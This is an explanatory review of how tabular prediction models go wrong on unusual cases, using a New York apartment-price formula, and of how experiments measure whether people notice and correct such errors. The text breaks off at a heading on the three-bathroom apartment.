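# Whether people notice when a learned model errs on an unusual case, in price and other tabular predictions

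## How a learned model goes wrong on an unusual case

Tabular prediction means estimating an unknown quantity from a row of named features. For a bank, these may be a borrower's income, debts and missed payments; for a property website, an apartment's bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. A learning algorithm uses a table of past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, to produce a model, which is a rule that turns the features of a new case into a predicted default risk or sale price. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use such models, and often a person looks at the prediction before making a decision. The final estimate then depends on how good the model is and how the person uses its prediction.

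Most new cases resemble many in the training data, and on these a decent model is often more accurate than unaided human judgment. On an unusual case, one unlike the training data, the same model can be badly wrong, yet its prediction has the same format and number of digits. A person might notice the mistake, because people know things about apartments that aren't in the data. Since 2018, researchers have been testing whether people do notice, whether they correct the prediction by enough, and whether they correct it more as cases become more unusual. This kind of mistake is easiest to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand.

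### The apartment model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built such a model for a series of experiments on how people use predictions. They took apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York City between 2013 and 2015 and fitted a linear regression, a method that finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the recorded prices. After rounding the weights for readability they had this formula:

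price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model explains 82% of the variance in the prices, so it predicts the price of most apartments in the neighbourhood reasonably well. For a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet that sold for $925,000, it predicts $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000 = $1,015,000.

For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. If the same apartment had one bathroom, the formula would give $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, and they would add the same amount to a studio or a penthouse.

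Few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two extra bathrooms in a 726-square-foot apartment. The weight of $350,000 per bathroom is still a fair summary of the sales, because the apartments sold with a second bathroom are usually larger. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list twenty typical apartments from their experiments. Five of them have two bathrooms, and all five have two or three bedrooms and at least 1,140 square feet. Floor area has its own weight in the formula, but some of the $350,000 probably reflects the extra bedrooms and whatever else tends to come with a family-sized home. The unusual apartment has the extra bathrooms but none of these other features.

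The size of the error here can't be measured because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment after finding no real sale that suited their design. They did have a less extreme real case, a 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The formula predicts a price of $1,190,000 for it, but it sold for $649,000.

The formula does not include the number of bedrooms, so any apartment with two bathrooms and 1,300 square feet gets a prediction of $1,740,000, whether it has one bedroom or three. Someone reading the full listing can therefore notice an oddity that is missing from the model's inputs. In this case the inputs partly reflect the oddity, because three bathrooms is strange for 726 square feet, but in a larger apartment they would not reflect it at all.

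Adding the bedroom count as an input barely helps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also made an eight-feature version that includes it, and that version predicts $1,475,960 for the three-bathroom apartment, about $40,000 less than the small model. They trace the error to the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which neither formula takes into account. A weighted sum treats each feature separately, so a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price however many bedrooms there are. A formula with a term for the ratio could do better if the training data included enough unusual apartments to estimate that term. The researchers also kept the bathroom weight, the floor-area weight and the constant from the small model when they built the eight-feature version, and fitted only the other six weights. Fitting all the weights freely might have given bathrooms a different value.

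### Out of range, or an odd combination

Extrapolation means predicting for inputs in a region where the training data hold few or no cases. Comparing each feature separately with its range in the training data can catch extreme values but miss unusual combinations. If the largest sale on record measured 4,000 square feet, this check would flag an apartment of 9,000. It would not flag the real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, because its number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms and area all lie within the ranges of the twenty typical apartments, which have zero to three bedrooms, one to two bathrooms and 532 to 1,990 square feet.

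A stricter test considers features jointly. According to *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022), the political scientists King and Zeng defined extrapolation in 2006 as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. For two features, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the dots on a chart. If bedrooms are plotted against bathrooms for the twenty typical apartments, the dot for one bedroom and two bathrooms falls outside the band, even though each number is ordinary on its own. But when features are correlated or numerous, the hull can enclose large areas with no data. *Everything all at once* (2025), on mixtures of environmental exposures, also cautions that points inside the hull may have little data near them.

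Distance from the centre of the data is the usual alternative, but the distance has to allow for correlation. The Mahalanobis distance does this, and *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* (2019) lists it among the standard tools for finding outliers. For two features, let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which a case differs from each average, and let ρ be the correlation between the features. Then

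D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the features usually rise together, the middle term lowers the total for a case that is high on both and raises it for a case that is high on one and low on the other.

The twenty typical apartments are enough to try it on. They average 1.5 bedrooms and 1.25 bathrooms, with standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.44 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two counts.

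| Apartment | Distance ignoring correlation | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | 2.39 | 1.89 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms | 1.78 | 2.59 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms | 3.98 | 5.38 |

The three-bedroom apartment looks more unusual than the one-bedroom with two bathrooms when the distance ignores correlation. Accounting for the correlation between bedrooms and bathrooms reverses the order, which agrees with what most people would think on reading the two listings. This sample has only twenty apartments, and the full set of sales would give different figures.

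For linear models, statisticians use a related measure called leverage. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) describes it as a multivariate distance from the centre of the training data and gives two customary thresholds for flagging a case: the highest leverage in the training data, or two or three times the average. Among the twenty apartments, with bedrooms and bathrooms as the features, the average leverage is 0.15 and the highest is 0.24. The one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms has a leverage of 0.40, which is above the highest training value and above twice the average (0.30), but below three times the average (0.45). Even a formal test therefore leaves some choice about what counts as unusual.

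Breaking the usual correlations among the features can matter much more than lying outside the hull. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) gives an example with a classic data set of 13 rows and two new points, both outside the hull. The estimated variance of the prediction is 5.3 for the point that follows the correlations and 1,689 for the point that breaks them. Both figures assume that a linear formula holds everywhere, so they measure uncertainty in the weights but don't account for any curve in the true relation beyond the data.

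Machine-learning papers often discuss these matters in terms of distributions, and call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of the features x, while p(y | x), the distribution of the outcome y given those features, stays the same. Using the Upper West Side model on a block of lofts with one bedroom and several bathrooms each would be covariate shift if buyers valued every type of apartment just as before. If buyers changed their minds about what a bathroom is worth, p(y | x) would change, which Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, call concept shift. They use label shift to mean a change in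 p(y), the mix of outcomes, and add that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three.

A single apartment can be unusual without any shift in the data distribution. The real one-bedroom with two bathrooms came from the same file of Upper West Side sales as the typical apartments, so it was a rare draw from the same distribution and not strictly out-of-distribution. A model can still predict its price poorly if the training data had too few similar apartments to have much influence on the weights.

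### What different models do beyond the data

The apartment formula is linear, so a tenth bathroom adds $350,000, just as a fourth does. Models built from decision trees, which are among the most common for tabular data, behave differently. A decision tree splits the training cases step by step, for example into apartments under and over 1,000 square feet, until each case is in a final group called a leaf. The prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf. Gradient boosting, the most popular way of combining trees, adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the trees before it.

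Since every leaf holds one fixed number, the prediction changes in steps and stays constant beyond the last one. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), which applies boosted trees to hard-drive failures, explains that outside a feature's training range a tree returns the value of the nearest leaf. If calendar year is a feature, every future year gets the leaf of the last years in the data. On the apartment data, a tree would treat an apartment with ten bathrooms as if it had the largest number of bathrooms in the sales.

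Trees handle odd combinations of ordinary values worse than this flatness suggests. Suppose a tree has only one split and is trained on the twenty typical apartments. If it splits on floor area at 1,000 square feet, the apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet is grouped with the eleven small apartments, whose prices average about $712,000. If it splits on one bathroom versus more than one, the same apartment is grouped with the five that have two bathrooms, whose prices average $2,176,000. The linear formula's prediction, $1,516,000, is between the two. Real ensembles are far larger but have the same problem, because the first split is the one that best sorts the typical apartments, regardless of how well it handles small apartments with many bathrooms.

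The contrast is clearer in simulated shops, where the true answer is known. In *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, Iyer (2026) simulated shops in which merchants cut prices by 10% to 40%, trained several kinds of model on their sales, and had each model predict what would happen if every planned cut deepened to 60%. In one set of shops, demand rises faster as cuts deepen, so a 40% cut multiplies sales by 3.6 and a 60% cut multiplies them by 9.9. LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, predicted a tenth of the true gain. It had no examples of cuts beyond 40%, so its predictions stayed flat for deeper cuts.

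Iyer also simulated shops in which demand levels off. A 40% price cut multiplies sales by 1.94 and a 60% cut by 2.00, so the last twenty points of discount add almost nothing. A log-linear model, which fits a linear formula to the logarithm of sales, predicted 16.8 times the true gain because its predicted sales kept rising steeply. When Iyer gave LightGBM each product's regular price and a rule that sales may not fall as the price drops, its prediction for the 60% cut matched the truth. Predicting flat sales worked in these shops, although it had worked badly where demand accelerates.

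The results above come from simulations whose demand curves Iyer chose. Iyer also tested the models on real sales, with mixed results. The test removed every price cut deeper than 30% from the training data and scored the models on those cuts, using only weeks with no advertising or special display. In records from 77 grocery stores, LightGBM's total error was 53% of sales, compared with 106% for the log-linear model. In a smaller set of household purchases, the log-linear model did slightly better, with an error of 46% against 50%. Which type of model extrapolates better depends on the shape of the true relationship where there is no data, so nobody can be sure in advance which to choose.

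Newer models can also go wrong outside the range of their training data. *TabularMath* (2026) tests nine tabular methods on tables generated from arithmetic word problems, with some answers larger than any in the training rows. Tree ensembles cannot predict values above the training maximum, and they got at most 0.2% of those answers right. TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, made predictions that rose with the true values beyond the training range. Its median R², a measure on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average, was 0.999 on a random split of the data and 0.76 on the out-of-range answers. Every other method had a negative median on the out-of-range answers, but even TabPFN got only 7.8% of them exactly right. A near miss would be good enough for an apartment price, so the R² is more relevant here, though housing markets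 don't follow exact rules as arithmetic problems do.

The model's output does little to help a user notice an error on an unusual case. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* that the constant predictions in a tree's leaves often become overconfident under distribution shift, so the stated uncertainty stays small where the error grows.

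### Unusual cases and wrong predictions

The apartment model can make large errors on typical apartments as well as unusual ones. One of the twenty typical apartments has three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The formula gives $1,970,000, and it sold for $2,530,000, so the prediction was $560,000 too low. For the unusual apartment, the real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, the prediction was $541,000 too high. The typical apartment's error is larger in dollars, but as a share of the sale price it is 22%, compared with 83% for the unusual one. Across all twenty typical apartments, the median error is about 14% and the largest is 38%.

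A person trying to correct the model would find nothing in the three-bedroom apartment's listing to suggest that the formula's price is half a million dollars too low. The one-bedroom's listing does contain a hint, which correctly suggests a lower price.

One apartment is not enough to estimate how often unusual listings get bad predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also deliberately looked for an apartment with misleading features on which the model erred badly, so the 83% figure reflects their selection as much as it reflects one-bedroom apartments in general. A fair estimate of how often such errors occur requires a large set of cases that nobody chose for their errors.

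In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) used boosted trees on features of each site to predict the number of fungal species in about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia. The worst-predicted tenth of the samples accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. Those samples came from thinly sampled places, with a mean of 8.0 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87.3 for the rest.

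Bad predictions tend to occur where data is sparse, but the model also predicts many samples there well, so sparseness is not a reliable sign of a bad prediction. A user who doesn't know which predictions are bad can only go by which cases are isolated. When Young and colleagues flagged the most isolated tenth of the samples, that tenth contained about 17% of the total error, or 1.67 times its proportional share. The tenth with the largest errors contained 39.7%.

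A much cruder flag, which marked the tenth of samples with the highest predicted number of species, did better, catching 1.94 times its share. This is mostly because errors grow with the size of the prediction. The average error was about 7 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions and about 72 in the highest quarter. The $560,000 error on a $2.5 million apartment is an example of the same effect. Someone concerned with total dollars lost therefore has good reason to check expensive apartments closely, even typical ones, while strange apartments matter more for percentage errors.

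Engineering data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) concerns the strength of thin curved shells and sorts test cases into fifths by distance from the nearest training cases. In the farthest fifth, most errors are close to zero, between −0.1 and 0.05, but a few predictions are far off, one of them by about 0.30. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025), by contrast, errors grow fairly steadily as the training data become sparser and as points lie farther from the data's centre, most of all for points that require extrapolation.

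The harm done by distance from the training data seems to depend on what the model had to learn. Bayram and Ahmed trained classifiers on artificial data, then shifted the inputs without changing the true rule. With two features, random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, lost between 0.1% and 2.08% of their performance. With four features, the complexity of the rule mattered most, and in most of those tests the models lost more than 25%. On real tables, Gardner and colleagues found drops in accuracy ranging from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting incomes in a new region, to 34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly. They included only data sets that showed a drop, so their range excludes shifts that did no harm.

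Figures of this kind are scarce for house prices. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025), on automated valuation in the American mortgage market, describes models that excel on routine properties in active markets and quickly get worse on unique ones, but it gives no figures.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that current measures of automatic detection largely treat spotting unfamiliar inputs and predicting a model's errors as separate tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that many detectors register only whether an input produces atypical internal values or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution. A one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and 1,300 square feet would pass any such detector that relied on the two-feature model, because the model receives the same inputs for it as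 for a two-bedroom apartment that sold for $2,000,000.

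## What counts as detecting an error

Experiments on learned models usually record a person's final estimate. For that estimate to improve on the model's prediction, the person has to notice that the case is unusual, infer that the model is therefore wrong about it, know whether the prediction is too high or too low, and change it by about the right amount. The word "detection" covers all four steps.

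Take the real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the formula's prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000 as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed it to participants, was $1.2 million. Imagine four people estimating its price:

- Ruth looks at the floor area and the model's price but never compares the bedrooms with the bathrooms. She enters $1.2 million.
- Omar notices the extra bathroom but assumes that the model has allowed for it. He also enters $1.2 million.
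- Helen notices it too and suspects that the model has handled it badly. She thinks of a second bathroom as a luxury that the model undervalues, so she enters $1.4 million.
- Pete realises that the prediction is too high and lowers it to $1.1 million, which is still $451,000 too much.

Ruth and Omar give the same answer but need different help. A message about the odd layout might be enough for Ruth. Omar already knows about the layout but needs to learn that the formula ignores bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think many participants who couldn't see the formula made Omar's mistake, because their guesses of the model's prediction were too low.

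People can also skip a step and still do well. Someone who knows the neighbourhood may think that no 750-square-foot apartment is worth $1.2 million, and lower the price without noticing the bathrooms.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws similar distinctions. It divides human oversight of AI systems into monitoring and intervention, and monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer notices them and how the overseer interprets them. In the apartment experiments the cue was always available, because every participant saw the number of bedrooms even when the model didn't use it. A loan officer who sees only a risk score can't notice an odd combination of income and debts.

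### Scoring a final estimate

Let m be the model's prediction, u the person's final estimate and a the actual price. The simplest measure is the deviation, |m − u|. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted a small deviation on typical apartments, because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. On unusual apartments, where the model's price was far too high, they took a large deviation as a sign that people were correcting it.

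Deviation shows that someone departed from the prediction, which suggests doubt about it, but it doesn't show in which direction. The signed difference, u − m, does: it is negative when the person goes below the model and positive when the person goes above. The error, |a − u|, shows how far the final estimate is from the truth, so it bears on whether the person changed the prediction by the right amount. For the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, the three measures give these scores:

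| Final estimate | Deviation | Signed difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $0 | $551,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | −$200,000 | $351,000 |
| $1,400,000 | $200,000 | +$200,000 | $751,000 |
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | $449,000 |

Estimates of $1.0 million and $1.4 million deviate equally from the model's prediction of $1.2 million, but the error of the higher one is more than twice as large. If half of a group enters $1.0 million and the other half $1.4 million, the average deviation is $200,000, the same as if everyone had entered $1.0 million. The average signed difference is zero, which is also what it would be if everyone had copied the model. Researchers therefore need both averages or, preferably, the full spread of estimates. For their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues committed in advance to the signed difference as their main measure.

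A correction is a change that brings the final estimate closer to the truth than the prediction was. That is a loose standard when the model is badly wrong. Here any estimate between $98,000 and $1.2 million counts as a correction, including the $200,000 in the table, which is less than a third of the sale price. Dividing the change by the model's error gives a more informative number:

share of the error removed = (m − u) / (m − a)

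The score is 1 when the person's estimate equals the true price. The estimate of $1.0 million scores 0.36 because it removes about a third of the error. The estimate of $200,000 scores 1.81 because it overshoots the true price, and the estimate of $1.4 million scores −0.36 because it makes the error larger.

None of these measures shows what the person noticed or believed. Stated confidence comes closer. After showing the prediction and before asking for the person's own estimate, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked how confident participants were that the model was right, on a five-point scale from confident it was wrong to confident it was right. A low rating is fairly direct evidence that someone believes the model has made a mistake. However, it doesn't show whether they think the prediction is too high or too low, and it may reflect distrust of the model in general. People's ratings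 may also not match what they do. In the first experiment, one group reported more confidence in the model than another but followed it no more closely.

The first step, noticing, is the hardest to measure. A study could ask people whether anything about the listing seems strange, but the question would make them look for oddities.

### First estimates and weight of advice

Some experiments ask for an estimate before showing the prediction and for another one afterwards. If u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the final one, then

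weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Weight of advice is 1 if the person adopts the model's prediction, 0.5 if the person averages it with their first estimate, and 0 if the person keeps the first estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this measure because a person whose final estimate is close to the model's may have moved a long way toward it or may have agreed with it from the start.

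A first estimate also shows whether seeing the prediction made someone less accurate. Suppose someone values the one-bedroom at $700,000, then sees the model's $1.2 million and settles on $950,000. Her weight of advice is 0.5. Without her first estimate, she would seem to have corrected the model, because her final estimate is $250,000 below its prediction. But her error grew from $51,000 to $301,000 after she saw the prediction.

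The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their averages. For an unusual apartment, this excludes people who independently made the same mistake as the model. Because the formula uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether people moved toward the prediction or away from it. Someone who first says $1.1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million, decides that both are too high and drops to $1.0 million gets a weight of 1, the same as someone who adopted the prediction.

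*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) used a signed version, (u₂ − u₁) / (m − u₁), which gives −1 for this person. Following common practice, it then counted negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This person therefore gets 0, the lowest score, while the unsigned formula gives them 1, the highest normal score.

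Their experiments also show why a low weight of advice on an unusual case doesn't prove that someone spotted an error. Students estimated the distances between European capitals or the calories in foods, then received advice that a computer generated by moving their first estimate up or down by 5% to 75%. They gave little weight to advice very close to their estimate, more to advice somewhat farther away, and then slowly less as the gap grew. In the capitals task, they ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time. The computer set the size of the gap, so the questions with distant advice were no more unusual than the others.

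An unusual apartment is likely to put the model's price far from the person's first estimate, and that distance alone can change the weight. A fair comparison would use typical apartments where the model's price and the first estimate are about as far apart, but these may be hard to find. A prediction of $1.2 million is 85% above a first estimate of $650,000, farther than any advice in the first two of these experiments. Schultze and colleagues also found that advice close to students' own estimates made them more confident even when they hardly changed those estimates, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that the advice had no effect.

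The timing of the first estimate matters too. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for it just before showing each prediction. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. In the full experiment, the researchers collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model.

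### Yes/no predictions

Many tabular models predict a category, such as whether a defendant will break the terms of release before trial. There is then no amount to get right, and a person who decides that the model is wrong automatically knows the right answer. The usual measure is the share of wrong predictions with which the person agrees:

rate of agreement with wrong predictions = wrong predictions the person agrees with / all wrong predictions

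*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) calls such agreement overtrust. A high rate of overtrust means that people either failed to notice the oddity or failed to conclude that the model was wrong, but doesn't show which.

People can also agree with a wrong prediction because they would have made the same mistake alone. A study can allow for this by having another group make the same decisions without seeing the predictions, as Liu and colleagues did. Any agreement between that group's answers and the wrong predictions is coincidence. A study can also record each person's first answer and count only the cases where it differed from the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) does this, on the grounds that the other cases don't clearly show reliance.

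*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept wrong advice when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. It uses people's first answers where they exist and otherwise estimates the rate from a control group that doesn't see the prediction. Suppose that 40% of the control group gives the same wrong answer as the model, and that 55% of the people who see the prediction do. The prediction then changed the answers of an estimated 15% of people, out of the 60% who would otherwise have disagreed, which gives a rate of 15/60, or 25%. The raw figure of 55% is much higher because it includes people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway.

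A low rate of agreement with wrong predictions doesn't establish detection either, since someone who rejects every prediction has a rate of zero. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that appropriate reliance requires people to use good advice as well as refuse bad advice. Researchers measure the refusal of good advice less often than the acceptance of bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, counts 13 studies that report over-reliance and 8 that report under-reliance.

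### The blanket discount

The same problem arises with prices. Someone who distrusts the model might take $200,000 off every prediction without reading the listings. On the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, this person would enter $1.0 million and remove 36% of the error. If an experiment scores only unusual apartments, this person will seem to have noticed the model's mistake, whether the measure is the deviation, the signed difference or the error.

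The person's estimates for the typical apartments show that they are not detecting the model's errors. One of these apartments has two bedrooms, one bathroom and 1,080 square feet. The model's rounded prediction is again $1.2 million, but the apartment sold for $1,250,000, so the discount raises the error from $50,000 to $250,000. Across the ten typical apartments in the test phase of the first experiment, the discount makes the estimate worse for nine and raises the average error from $165,000 to $286,000.

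Detection should therefore appear as a difference between cases:

extra correction = average (u − m) on unusual cases − average (u − m) on typical cases

The blanket discounter's score is −$200,000 − (−$200,000) = 0. Someone who recognises that the model's prices for the unusual cases are too high will have a negative score. The typical and unusual cases should have similar predicted prices, because some people discount by a percentage. Taking 15% off every prediction removes $90,000 from one of $600,000 and $180,000 from one of $1.2 million. If the unusual apartments were the expensive ones, the larger discount would look like extra correction.

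Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on uncertain evidence, makes the same distinction for yes/no judgements. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check the output of AI systems. They separate sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily someone reports an error given the same evidence. If H is the share of wrong predictions that a person flags and F is the share of correct predictions that the person flags, the standard measure of sensitivity is

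d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Suppose two people each flag half of the wrong predictions. If one of them also flags half of the correct predictions, that person's d′ is 0, no better than tossing a coin. If the other flags only 10% of the correct ones, d′ is about 1.28. A test made up entirely of wrong predictions would score them equally.

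*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that showing people a recommendation can change how much evidence they want before they decide. If a new display leads people to reject more predictions, they may have become better at recognising errors, or just more willing to reject any prediction, right or wrong.

Models get some typical cases wrong and some unusual cases right, so comparing unusual cases with typical ones is also different from comparing wrong predictions with correct ones. In the apartment experiments, the model's price was too high, or almost certainly too high, for every unusual apartment, so a person who habitually marked down odd apartments would have done well. To test whether people detect errors or only oddities, an experiment would also need some unusual apartments that the model prices correctly and some that it prices too low. Liu and colleagues came closer,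 since the model was right about some of their out-of-distribution cases and wrong about others.

### People who had no model

Overreliance means following a wrong prediction when the person could have done better, so measuring it requires knowing roughly how well people do without the prediction. Suppose people who never see the model value the one-bedroom at $1.15 million on average. Those who see the model and enter $1.2 million have lost little by following it. Their main problem is not knowing what such apartments cost, which a warning about the model wouldn't fix.

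Now suppose that the group without the model averages $750,000 and the group with it averages $1.0 million. The people with the model have taken $200,000 off its prediction, but their estimates are still $250,000 higher than they would probably have been without it. Anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier, would produce this result. We would miss that pull if we compared the estimates only with the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a group without a model in their first two experiments, and in the third they used participants' own first estimates as the comparison.

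*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a stricter standard by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell which predictions to follow. Someone who accepted the right number of predictions, but the wrong ones, would have a perfect overall rate of agreement, and their whole loss would be of the second kind.

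### Cases with no true price

The invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms has no sale price, so nobody can calculate how far off an estimate is or how much of the model's error it removes. If one person enters $800,000 and another $300,000, the second has the larger deviation, but nobody can tell which estimate is more accurate.

Researchers can still measure the deviation, the signed difference, stated confidence and weight of advice for an invented apartment, because none of these uses the actual price. They can also compare the estimates with those of people who had no model, and the size of the change with the changes on typical apartments. One advantage of an invented apartment is that it can allow comparisons between groups that used different models. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave different predictions for the real one-bedroom, which ruled out comparing their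 groups, but their rounded predictions for the invented apartment were the same.

Treating lower estimates as better still assumes that the model's price is too high. That assumption is well supported here because the formula adds so much for the two extra bathrooms, so there is good reason to prefer an estimate of $1.2 million to the model's rounded price of $1.5 million. There is much less reason to prefer $600,000 to $800,000, because the further reduction could be an improvement or an overshoot. Independent appraisers could supply a reference price, but they also see few apartments like this one, so their estimates could be wrong for the same reason as the participants'.

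## The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They released the results in 2018 and published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In the first two experiments they tested whether people estimate apartment prices better with a model than without one, and whether seeing the model's formula helps them correct its mistakes.

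The researchers expected that seeing the formula would help, but they also saw that it might do harm, since someone who understands a model may follow it more closely. Before collecting any data, they therefore registered the neutral hypothesis that the groups would differ in how well they corrected the model on unusual apartments.

### The design

For Experiment 1, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person received $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, presented either with its formula or as a black box that showed only predictions. The fifth group had no model.

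Every participant saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For the typical apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave identical predictions after rounding. Any difference in how the four groups with a model priced these apartments therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

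The instructions for the formula groups explained in plain English how the model adds up a price. All participants with a model had to say correctly how many features it used before they could start. They then trained on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, entered their own estimate and learned the actual sale price. The group without a model did the same without the prediction.

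In the test phase participants saw twelve new apartments and did not learn the sale prices as they went along. Those with a model went through three steps for each apartment:

1. They guessed what the model would predict and rated their confidence in that guess.
2. They saw the prediction and rated their confidence that it was right.
3. They entered their own estimate of the sale price and rated their confidence in it.

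Ten of the twelve apartments were typical, and the researchers chose them so that the model would be neither unusually good nor unusually bad on them. They drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments from the sales on which the two models agreed and sorted the errors within each set. They then averaged the largest errors across the sets, the second largest, and so on. The resulting ten representative errors ranged from $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high. For each one, they picked one apartment for the training phase and one for the test phase.

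The typical apartments in the test came in random order, but the two unusual ones always came last. Earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, so an absurd price early on could have changed the answers for all the later apartments. The drawback is that everyone reached the unusual apartments after seeing the model do a reasonable job on twenty typical ones, and some were probably getting tired or bored by then.

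Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new participants. Since few Americans are used to Manhattan prices, the researchers divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to the national median.

### Typical apartments

On the ten typical apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one:

| Group | Average error, Experiment 1 | Average error, Experiment 2 |
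|---|---|---|
| Formula, two features | $233,000 | $22,000 |
| Formula, eight features | $248,000 | $26,000 |
| Black box, two features | $232,000 | $23,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $234,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | $331,000 | $31,000 |

In Experiment 1, the four groups with a model averaged about $237,000, 28% less than the group without one. The difference is far too large to be chance, with t(1245) = 15.28. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and the number in brackets reflects the sample size. With samples this large, a t statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is conventionally significant. Experiment 2 gave the same result, with t(745) = 10.62.

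The model alone did better still, with an average error of $165,000 in its rounded predictions for these ten apartments. Participants who copied every prediction would have had half the error of the group without a model. Instead, their estimates differed from the model's by about $150,000 per apartment, which made them less accurate on average.

Seeing the formula taught people how the model worked. When they guessed its predictions, those with the two-feature formula were wrong by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups with a model. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Their own price estimates differed from the model's predictions by $155,000, against $151,000 for the black-box group, and the difference wasn't significant. In Experiment 1 they also rated their confidence in the model a quarter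 of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in Experiment 2.

### One bedroom, two bathrooms

The eleventh apartment in the test was the real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.2 million after rounding, and the eight-feature model predicted $1.1 million.

Here, people with a model made larger errors than people without one (t(1245) = −7.99 in Experiment 1 and t(745) = −6.41 in Experiment 2). They did correct the model to some extent, since their errors were smaller than the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's predicted price acted as an anchor.

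Unfamiliarity with this apartment layout doesn't fully explain the errors of participants who had a model. People from the same pool, given the same information about the apartment, came closer to the sale price without one.

Participants who saw the model's formula made larger errors on this apartment than those who saw the model as a black box. The difference was significant in Experiment 1 (F(1,994) = 31.98, p < 0.001) and smaller but still significant in Experiment 2 (F(1,594) = 7.16, p = 0.008).

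### One bedroom, three bathrooms

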